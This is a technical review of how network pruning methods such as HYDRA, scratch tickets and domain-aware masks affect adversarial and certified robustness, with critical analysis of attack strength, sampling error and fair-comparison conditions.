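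The scratch tickets that Fu and colleagues found on ImageNet with a one-step attack did not collapse in this way, although the perturbation budgets were only 2/255 and 4/255. The result for HARP's ResNet-18 on SVHN is more worrying, because its robust accuracy was 21 points lower under AutoAttack than under 10-step PGD.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for robustness tests in 2019. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, testers should use several kinds of attack, check that each has converged, and include adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. AutoAttack covers the first two points fairly well but is not adaptive. Cinà et al. (2025), in *AttackBench*, recommend testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones, to avoid overly optimistic results. They also found errors in attack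 code that stopped some attacks from finishing properly. Such errors raise the measured robust accuracy, so testers have no obvious reason to look for them.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack drives nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which makes them hard to tell apart. It also cites earlier work that found AutoAttack's perturbations easy to detect. Detectability matters if a system screens its inputs, but it doesn't affect whether a network resists every perturbation within the allowed limit.

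### Stronger attacks on HYDRA's networks

Sehwag and colleagues checked for gradient masking by increasing the number of PGD steps to as many as 1,000, with a step size of 2.5ε divided by the number of steps. At 50 steps, each step is 0.4/255, so the steps total 20/255, enough to cross the permitted range of 16/255. Beyond a certain number of steps, robust accuracy hardly fell, including at 99% pruning. They also checked with AutoAttack, comparing a dense VGG16 with one at 95% pruning.

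| Attack on VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Dense | 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | 51.9% | 48.7% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 51.2% | 48.1% |
| AutoAttack | 48.3% | 44.8% |

AutoAttack lowered the dense network's robust accuracy by 3.6 points and the pruned network's by 3.9. (The paper gives the second drop as 3.7, which does not match its own figures.) If the learned mask worked mainly against PGD, the pruned network should have lost far more than the dense one. The mask therefore seems to preserve real robustness, at least as measured by AutoAttack.

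The extra PGD steps alone could not have shown this. In the rounding example, a thousand steps along a zero gradient achieve no more than ten steps would. AutoAttack is more informative because it changes the loss and includes an attack that uses no gradients.

Sehwag and colleagues give AutoAttack figures only at 95% pruning, although HYDRA's largest gains are at 99%. Zhao and Wressnegger later tested HYDRA networks at 99% pruning and found robust accuracy about five points lower under AutoAttack than under 10-step PGD, for both ResNet-18 and VGG16. This drop is slightly larger than the one at 95%, but 10-step PGD is also a weaker attack than the 50-step PGD with restarts used there.

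### Pruning networks without adversarial training

Most of the evidence so far concerns networks pruned with robustness in mind. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, by Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle, instead tests how ordinary pruning affects the robustness of ordinary networks. They trained four architectures on benign images and pruned them with nine methods, which removed single weights, kernels or whole filters, by magnitude or at random. After each round of training they removed half of the remaining weights, until one in 64 was left.

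The tests used three attacks, each with four budgets and a different measure of distance. PGD limits the largest change to any input value, the Carlini–Wagner attack limits the straight-line (ℓ2) distance, and the Brendel–Bethge attack limits the number of changed pixels. All attacks targeted the pruned network, not the dense original. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class image set, after magnitude pruning of individual weights across the whole network.

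| Compression | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign accuracy | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| PGD, budget 1/255 | 34.8% | 37.7% | 34.7% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Up to 120 pixels changed | 33.9% | 37.2% | 33.2% | 24.2% | 13.4% |

At 16× compression, benign accuracy is slightly higher than at the start, but robust accuracy under both attacks has fallen by more than half. Testing only benign accuracy would miss this loss of robustness.

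Merkle and colleagues also identify "sweet spots" at 2× and 4× compression, where robust accuracy sometimes rose by up to 3.4 points. These gains are less certain. They tested the ResNet-18 on only 256 images, and at an accuracy of about 35% the sampling error alone is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 256) ≈ 3.0 percentage points

The results are averages over five training runs, which reduces the noise from training but not the noise from the choice of images. Comparing networks on the same images removes some of the noise from image choice. Gains of three points could still be due to chance, but the 19-point loss at 16× is too large for that.

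Merkle and colleagues found it intriguing that some heavily filter-pruned networks were more robust than the unpruned one against the ℓ2 attack but not against the other attacks. One possible explanation is that the ℓ2 attack works badly on these networks, and a gradient-free attack would help to check this. Merkle and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks because, they write, gradient masking "is not an issue in the pruning setting". That assumption is reasonable for magnitude pruning on benign images, where no attack influences the mask, but it does not carry over to HYDRA, which learns its scores directly from the results of PGD.

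### The 2024 survey and benchmark

Published results for robust pruning are hard to compare because papers differ in their networks, pruning ratios and attacks. In their 2024 survey, Piras and colleagues classify 26 methods and give AutoAttack results for nine of them. They classify each method by when it prunes (before, during or after training) and how it prunes, including whether it removes single weights or larger structures and which criterion it uses. HYDRA prunes after adversarial training, removes single weights and ranks them by learned scores.

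They then retested methods under a common protocol based on AutoAttack and found that some published claims of robustness were too high. The protocol also plots robust accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets, which can expose a failing attack. At a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a network that gives one answer per image can do no better than chance on CIFAR-10. If the curve levels off well above chance as the budget grows, the attack is missing adversarial examples.

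HARP and HYDRA ranked among the stronger methods, but so did FlyingBird, which selects weights by magnitude and changes its mask during adversarial training. Learned scores are therefore not the only good way to choose a robust mask. Magnitude seems to work better when the mask can change as the weights adapt than when the network is pruned once after training. Sehwag and colleagues likewise credit ADMM with improving on plain magnitude pruning of robust networks.

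The benchmark did not reproduce the published robustness of scratch tickets, and neither did the short search that Piras and colleagues ran for S2AP. The two teams share members, so these failures are not fully independent.

### A defence that switches between scratch tickets

Randomised defences are especially hard to test. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one ticket often fail on another, even when both come from the same randomly initialised network. Their defence uses this by storing six masks, with densities from 5% to 30%, and picking one at random each time it classifies an image. The attacker may know all six masks but not which one will be used next.

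Stochastic activation pruning, an earlier defence of this kind, drops parts of a network's signal at random during use. Sehwag and colleagues cite it as a method that gives "a false sense of security", because an adaptive attacker can reduce its robustness.

Fu and colleagues tested the switching defence with ordinary attacks and with two adaptive ones. The ordinary attacks draw one ticket at random and build the adversarial example against it. The defence then draws its own ticket, so the two match only one time in six. The first adaptive attack averages the gradients of all six tickets at every PGD step:

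g = (1/6) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(fᵢ(x), y)

where fᵢ is the network with mask i. The second averages the six tickets' predictions and attacks the result as if it were a single network. All the results below use CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255.

| Defence and attack | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 20-step PGD | 50.2% | 52.3% |
| Dense, AutoAttack | 46.4% | 49.7% |
| Switching, 20-step PGD on one ticket | 63.9% | 67.6% |
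| Switching, averaged gradients | 57.6% | 65.0% |
| Switching, averaged predictions | 59.1% | 62.1% |
| Switching, AutoAttack on one ticket | 51.9% | 56.1% |

For ResNet-18, the defence's advantage over the dense network shrinks from 13.7 points under PGD to 5.5 under AutoAttack. Its benign accuracy is 77.5%, compared with 81.7% for the dense network.

AutoAttack is stronger than the adaptive attacks on both networks, even though it targets only one ticket and they use all six. The adaptive attacks are therefore far from the worst case. They build on 20-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack's methods. The obvious next step is to run AutoAttack's methods on all six tickets at once. AutoAttack has a version for random defences that averages gradients over repeated runs, but Fu and colleagues report using the default settings.

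#### How low could the true figure be?

Let cᵢ(x′) be 1 if ticket i classifies the perturbed image x′ correctly and 0 if it does not. The chance that the defence answers correctly is the average of the six values. The attacker has to choose one x′ for all the tickets, so

min over x′ of (1/6) Σᵢ cᵢ(x′) ≥ (1/6) Σᵢ min over x′ of cᵢ(x′)

The right-hand side is what the attacker could achieve with a separate perturbation for each ticket. Its average over the test images is the mean robust accuracy of the individual tickets. Switching therefore never gives lower robust accuracy than that mean, and it gives higher robust accuracy only when no single perturbation fools every ticket that is vulnerable on its own.

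Fu and colleagues report AutoAttack results for four of the six ResNet-18 tickets, and these average 44.7%. If the other two are similar and AutoAttack is accurate on single tickets, the defence's true robust accuracy is between about 44.7% and 51.9%. The dense network's robust accuracy is 46.4%, so switching could be anywhere from 1.7 points worse to 5.5 points better.

Their results at a larger budget raise further doubts. When the budget rose from 8/255 to 12/255, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by only 5.3 points for the dense ResNet-18, to 41.1%, by 2.2 for the switching defence, and by 0.2 for one WideResNet-32 ticket. The N-FGSM network in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* has the same architecture as their ResNet-18 and similar robust accuracy at 8/255, but it scored 14 points lower at 12/255. Training differences might explain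 part of this gap. The attack at 12/255 may also have failed to use its full budget. The dense network's result at 8/255 is in line with other papers, so any such problem may affect only the larger budget.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Even with a strong attack, differences in the set-up can be larger than the difference between two pruning methods. A fair comparison should keep the following the same:

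- Training data and loss. The dense VGG16 had 44.2% robust accuracy with the older adversarial training that Sehwag and colleagues used for their ADMM comparison. It had 51.9% with the newer recipe and its 500,000 extra images. That difference of 7.7 points is about as large as HYDRA's whole advantage over magnitude pruning at 99%.
- Perturbation budget and attack. This includes the number of steps and restarts, since 100 restarts instead of 10 lowered HYDRA's figures by more than half a point.
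- Architecture. Removing 90% of the weights cost the wide WRN-28-10 only 0.3 points of robust accuracy, but it cost the smaller WRN-28-4 2.0 points. Names can hide differences too. Fu and colleagues write "ResNet18" for a PreActResNet-18, which orders the operations in each block differently.
- Fine-tuning. If one method gets more epochs or a better loss after pruning, its final accuracy does not measure the quality of its mask.
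- Achieved sparsity. The requested ratio can be misleading, as with double-scoring, which removed 81% of the weights when asked for 90%. In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, the structured methods left the fully connected layers alone, so those networks kept slightly more weights than their compression rates suggest.
- Tuning. Sehwag and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training images to choose their settings, then trained on all of them for the final results. Choosing settings on the test images would favour whichever method has more of them to adjust.
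- Number of runs. If robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two methods with n runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For HYDRA on a ResNet-18 at 99% pruning, σ was about 1.4 points in the S2AP experiments. Each method would then need 16 runs before a one-point difference reached two standard errors. Fu and colleagues averaged only three.

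## Certified robustness, corrupted images and text

An attack can miss adversarial examples, but a certificate covers every perturbation within the budget. Certified accuracy can therefore only be too low, apart from the small chance of error in randomized smoothing:

certified accuracy = true robust accuracy − share of robust images that the method fails to certify

Gradient masking cannot inflate a certified result, but a pruning mask can raise certified accuracy without making the network more robust if it makes the network easier to certify.

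### HYDRA's certified results

Sehwag and colleagues also ran HYDRA with three kinds of certified training, using the same certified loss to train the network, choose the mask and fine-tune. One was randomized smoothing, with 10,000 noisy copies of each image and at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. The other two, CROWN-IBP and MixTrain, compute bounds on each neuron's value. They work only on small networks, so the experiments used CNN-large, which has 2.46 million weights, and a network with 0.21 million. The perturbation budget was 2/255 throughout. The table gives certified accuracy with magnitude pruning, then with HYDRA.

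| | Dense | 90% pruned | 95% pruned | 99% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 61.1 | 59.6 / 60.7 | 56.8 / 59.9 | 44.1 / 54.4 |
| Smoothing, WRN-28-4, SVHN | 62.2 | 62.2 / 62.3 | 61.4 / 62.0 | 45.0 / 59.6 |
| CROWN-IBP, CNN-large, CIFAR-10 | 45.5 | 46.9 / 47.0 | 46.1 / 46.2 | 34.6 / 39.4 |
| MixTrain, CNN-large, CIFAR-10 | 47.7 | 47.1 / 49.6 | 39.3 / 45.3 | 25.8 / 35.3 |
| MixTrain, CNN-large, SVHN | 56.9 | 57.0 / 57.9 | 19.6 / 53.7 | 19.6 / 19.6 |

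As with adversarial training, HYDRA's advantage with smoothing is small at 90% pruning and large at 99%. The VGG16 pruned to 1% of its weights retained 89% of the dense network's certified accuracy with HYDRA and 72% with magnitude pruning. It is hard to tell how much of this gain follows from higher benign accuracy, because the published benign accuracies for magnitude pruning probably contain a copying error. They are identical for VGG16 and WRN-28-4 at every pruning ratio on both datasets.

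With CROWN-IBP, learned scores matter only at extreme pruning ratios. Across both networks and both datasets, HYDRA's average advantage was 0.4 points at 90% and 95% pruning, and 5.4 points at 99%.

The largest gap in the paper, 34.1 points, comes from MixTrain on SVHN at 95% pruning. The magnitude-pruned network's benign and certified accuracy were both 19.6%, which is the share of SVHN test images that show the digit 1, so the network almost certainly predicted 1 for every image. HYDRA's network collapsed in the same way at 99% pruning. The gap therefore reflects a training failure that a lower learning rate during fine-tuning might have prevented. Without this case, HYDRA's average gain with MixTrain falls from 8.8 points to 6.5.

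### When pruning raises certified accuracy

Some pruned networks have higher certified accuracy than the dense ones. With CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, pruning CNN-large by 90% with HYDRA raised its certified accuracy from 45.5% to 47.0%. Magnitude pruning reached 46.9%, so learned scores do not explain the gain.

Sparsity may not explain the improvement either. In an appendix, Sehwag and colleagues pruned the same network at six ratios from 10% to 90%, and certified accuracy stayed between 45.9% and 46.1%. If sparsity caused the improvement, removing 90% of the weights should help more than removing 10%. Fine-tuning also gave all six networks an extra round of training. The dense network had spent only the last 40 of its 100 epochs at the full perturbation budget, so it may not have finished improving. Training it for longer would test this, but Sehwag and colleagues do not report doing so. The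 appendix also gives 46.1% at 90% pruning instead of 47.0%, so the gain could be as small as 0.6 points.

With MixTrain on CIFAR-10, however, HYDRA raised CNN-large from 47.7% to 49.6%, while magnitude pruning lowered it slightly to 47.1%. Both pruned networks were fine-tuned, so the choice of which weights to prune made a difference in this case.

#### Why sparsity could tighten the bounds

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, give two reasons why a sparse network should be easier to certify. The first concerns the width of the intervals. Suppose the verifier knows each input to a layer only to within a radius r. After the layer's weights W, the radius becomes

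r′ = |W|·r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Every removed weight therefore makes the interval narrower or leaves it unchanged. With weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 and a radius of 0.1 for each input, the output has a radius of 0.175. Removing the two smallest weights reduces it to 0.14. This helps only if the gap between the correct class and the others does not shrink just as much.

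The second reason concerns the activation function ReLU. If a neuron's input lies between 0.1 and 0.6, ReLU passes it on unchanged, so the verifier can treat the neuron as linear. If the input lies between −0.2 and 0.3, the neuron is unstable, because ReLU may or may not replace the value with zero. The verifier can check the two cases separately, but 20 unstable neurons already give about a million combinations. When time runs out, it has to use looser bounds for the rest. Pruning tends to reduce the number of unstable neurons, but removing all of them would make the network linear around each image and unable to represent much.

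#### What happened in the experiments

Li and colleagues pruned a seven-layer network in 16 rounds, removing a fifth of the remaining weights each time. After each round, they reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained them for as many epochs as the dense network. This removes the advantage that HYDRA's pruned networks got from fine-tuning. The table shows certified accuracy for the best subnetwork from each method.

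| Training and budget | Dense | Magnitude pruning | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 43.0 | 50.1 | 48.3 |
| Certified, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 |
| Certified, SVHN, 2/255 | 62.0 | 67.3 | 66.3 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Adversarial, SVHN, 2/255 | 2.0 | 31.0 | 41.5 |

Pruning raises certified accuracy most in adversarially trained networks, but mostly because it makes them easier to certify. On CIFAR-10, magnitude pruning raised certified accuracy from 1.5% to 23.5%, while accuracy under attack fell from 68.6% to 55.4%. True robust accuracy lies between these two figures, so it was between 1.5% and 68.6% before pruning and between 23.5% and 55.4% afterwards, and may well have fallen. The average time to check an image also dropped from 279 seconds to 135, against a limit of 300.

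After certified training on CIFAR-10, benign accuracy rose from 54.1% to 61.0% with magnitude pruning, and certified accuracy rose too. Sparsity seems to have helped the training here as well as the verifier.

The size of these gains is uncertain. Li and colleagues checked only 200 images per dataset, which gives a sampling error of about 3.5 points when accuracy is near 50%. They also chose the best of the 16 subnetworks using those same images, which favours the pruned networks. All nine pruning methods beat the dense network at the smaller budgets on all three datasets, which suggests a real effect. But the methods shared one dense baseline per dataset, so these comparisons are not independent. At 8/255, magnitude pruning and HYDRA improved on the dense network by half a point or less.

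Learned scores had no consistent advantage over magnitude pruning. Magnitude pruning was slightly ahead after certified training, while after adversarial training HYDRA was 10.5 points ahead on SVHN and 5.5 behind on Fashion-MNIST. This is compatible with HYDRA's original results, because its best certified subnetwork on CIFAR-10 kept 11% of the weights, and at that density the choice of mask had made little difference with CROWN-IBP.

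Li and colleagues got their best certified results on CIFAR-10 by training with a penalty on unstable neurons. For a neuron with lower bound l and upper bound u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u/γ²)

where γ is the neuron's scale in batch normalisation. If the bounds have opposite signs, l·u is negative and the penalty grows towards 1. With magnitude pruning, this reached 51.2% at 2/255 and 31.5% at 8/255. Adding the same penalty to HYDRA raised its result at 2/255 from 48.3% to 49.0%.

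### The claim that pruning cannot hurt robustness

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, make a stronger claim for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns a policy for choosing actions that earn rewards. Their attacker alters what the policy observes by up to ε but does not change the real state of the world. They prove that the attack can reduce the policy's expected total reward by at most

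α·c·L̃·ε

where α depends on the size of the rewards and how much future rewards count, and c depends on the type of policy. L̃ is an upper limit on how much the network can magnify a change in its input. For activation functions that do not magnify changes themselves, it is the product over all layers of

min( ‖W‖_F, √(‖W‖₁·‖W‖_∞) )

The first term is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The second uses the largest column sum and the largest row sum of the absolute weights. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase either term, so pruning cannot increase the bound.

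The proof assumes a feedforward network and either a softmax policy or a Gaussian policy with fixed noise. It also assumes that the remaining weights do not change after pruning. Fine-tuning breaks this last assumption because it can make the weights larger. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge this and add that removing weights does not necessarily lower a more precise local bound.

The larger problem is that pruning can reduce the upper bound on the damage while increasing the actual damage. Suppose two neurons both copy a positive input x, and the output is the first minus 0.9 times the second, or 0.1x. Pruning the −0.9 weight makes the output x, so the network becomes ten times as sensitive to changes in x and therefore less robust. Yet L̃ falls from about 1.90 to 1.41, and the theorem still holds for this network.

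The bound also cannot help to choose a mask, since removing any weight satisfies the theorem. Removing every weight brings the bound to zero but leaves a policy that ignores its observations. To account for this, Pedley and colleagues bound the total loss under attack by the sum of the original policy's shortfall, the performance lost through pruning, and the damage from the attack.

Their experiments used three simulated robots and pruned the networks during training. For each method, they picked the pruning ratio with the best combination of normal reward and reward under attack, and compared the resulting policy with the unpruned one. Most of the pruned policies got more reward under attack, on average up to 1.37 times as much. But on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, magnitude pruning with a straight-through estimator reached only 0.90 times the unpruned reward under attack. Random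 pruning had a larger average gain than magnitude pruning on all three robots. If the gains are real, they seem to come from having fewer weights rather than from choosing which weights to keep. None of the methods learned importance scores with an adversarial loss.

### Corrupted images and unfamiliar domains

Noise, blur and fog also change an image, but they are not designed to fool a particular network. They are often much larger than an adversarial perturbation, so a guarantee at 2/255 does not cover most of them.

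Gaussian noise is an exception, because randomized smoothing already tests it. With noise of standard deviation σ, smoothing certifies an image up to an ℓ2 distance R only if the network gives the correct answer on a share of noisy copies of at least

Φ(R/σ)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. HYDRA's experiments used σ = 0.25, or about 64 on the scale from 0 to 255, and R = 110/255. The required share is therefore 95.8%. HYDRA's VGG16 with 99% of its weights removed had 54.4% certified accuracy, so its accuracy on images with this much noise must be at least 0.544 × 0.958, or about 52%. The same calculation guarantees only 42% for the magnitude-pruned network. These are minimum figures, so they don't prove that HYDRA's network handles noise better, and the network trained on this kind of noise. They don't cover blur or fog.

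Another test of robustness is a change of domain, where a network might train on photographs, paintings and sketches and then have to classify cartoons. In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) learn a mask for this problem on the fixed weights of a trained ResNet-50. As in supermask sampling, each weight has a learned number λ that sets its probability of being kept, σ(λ), where σ is now the sigmoid function. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty for missing the target density, and training uses no adversarial examples.

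The method also favours weights that are useful in every training domain. It computes the gradient for each weight separately in each domain and compares the signs:

S = −(average over all pairs of domains of sign(gₘ)·sign(gₙ))

If three domains all push a weight in the same direction, S is −1. If two push it up and one pushes it down, one pair agrees and two disagree, so S is 1/3. The method averages S over time and then replaces λ with λ − αS, which raises the keep-probability of weights on which the domains agree. After training, it keeps every weight whose adjusted λ is above zero.

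Moderate pruning with this method did not reduce accuracy on unseen domains. Averaged over five benchmarks, that accuracy was 65.7% for the dense network, 65.9% with 40% of the weights removed and 62.2% with 80% removed. Sazdar and colleagues write that the method keeps over 98% of the dense accuracy at 80% pruning, but these averages give about 95%. On PACS, a benchmark with seven classes of objects in four visual styles, accuracy at 80% pruning was 86.0% with the learned mask and 46.9% with magnitude pruning. The comparison is uneven because the mask was trained for up to 100,000 steps, while the magnitude-pruned network was not fine-tuned.

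Learning the mask helped even without the comparison between domains. With α set to zero, the results were almost the same at low pruning ratios and worse at high ones.

#### Weak attacks on the domain-aware masks

Sazdar and colleagues also claim that their masks make networks more robust to natural corruptions and adversarial attacks, but they report results only for attacks in their robustness section. The table gives accuracy on unseen PACS domains.

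| Attack | Dense | 80% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 62.7% | 70.9% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 24.4% | 46.2% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 4.4% | 4.1% |

At 8/255, the dense network appears 42 points more robust under the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) than under PGD, so the FGSM results are weak evidence of robustness. PGD is a stronger attack, but it ran for at most ten steps here. Mask training also kept lowering the ordinary loss, which may have enlarged the outputs and weakened PGD. AutoAttack would better test whether the 22-point advantage at 2/255 is real.

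Even if the advantage is real, it would not show that agreement between domains makes a network robust, because Sazdar and colleagues attacked only the dense network and their own pruned one. A mask learned with α = 0 might have done just as well. They suggest that attackers exploit the same weights that are specific to one domain, but note that disagreement between domains and sensitivity to small input changes are different quantities.

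### Robust tickets in language models

Text has no direct equivalent of a small change in pixel value, because replacing one word with another is always a discrete step. Attacks on text classifiers typically swap words or characters while trying to preserve the meaning. Measured robustness therefore depends on which substitutions the tester allows, and it is harder than for images to set a standard limit on how much an attack can change the input.

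Learned masks can also be trained with an adversarial loss in language models. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach because ordinary winning tickets in language models are even less robust than the full models. Ordinary image classifiers showed a similar pattern at high pruning ratios, keeping their benign accuracy but losing their robustness.

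Their method learns a mask over the model's weights with random gates instead of a fixed ranking. The gates follow the hard concrete distribution. In its usual form, a gate with trainable number a starts from a random u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ( (log u − log(1 − u) + a)/β )

g = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

where β controls how sharply the values cluster near 0 and 1. The stretch in the second line lets the gate reach exactly 0 or exactly 1. As with relaxed Bernoulli gates, gradient descent can use the slope in between, and the sparsity penalty depends on the probability that each gate is open. An adversarial loss then guides the search towards masks that preserve both accuracy and robustness.

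Zheng and colleagues report a significant improvement in robustness over earlier tickets, so HYDRA's main idea, choosing the mask with the loss one cares about, seems to work outside images too. This doesn't show that importance scores are the best way to choose the mask, because their method uses gates and a sparsity penalty instead of HYDRA's ranking.

Scaling either approach to a large language model would take a lot of memory. A model with 7 billion weights needs 7 billion scores, which take up 28 GB at 32 bits each, and SGD with momentum doubles that. The search would also need a different adversarial loss, because attackers often try to make such models produce forbidden text rather than a wrong label.
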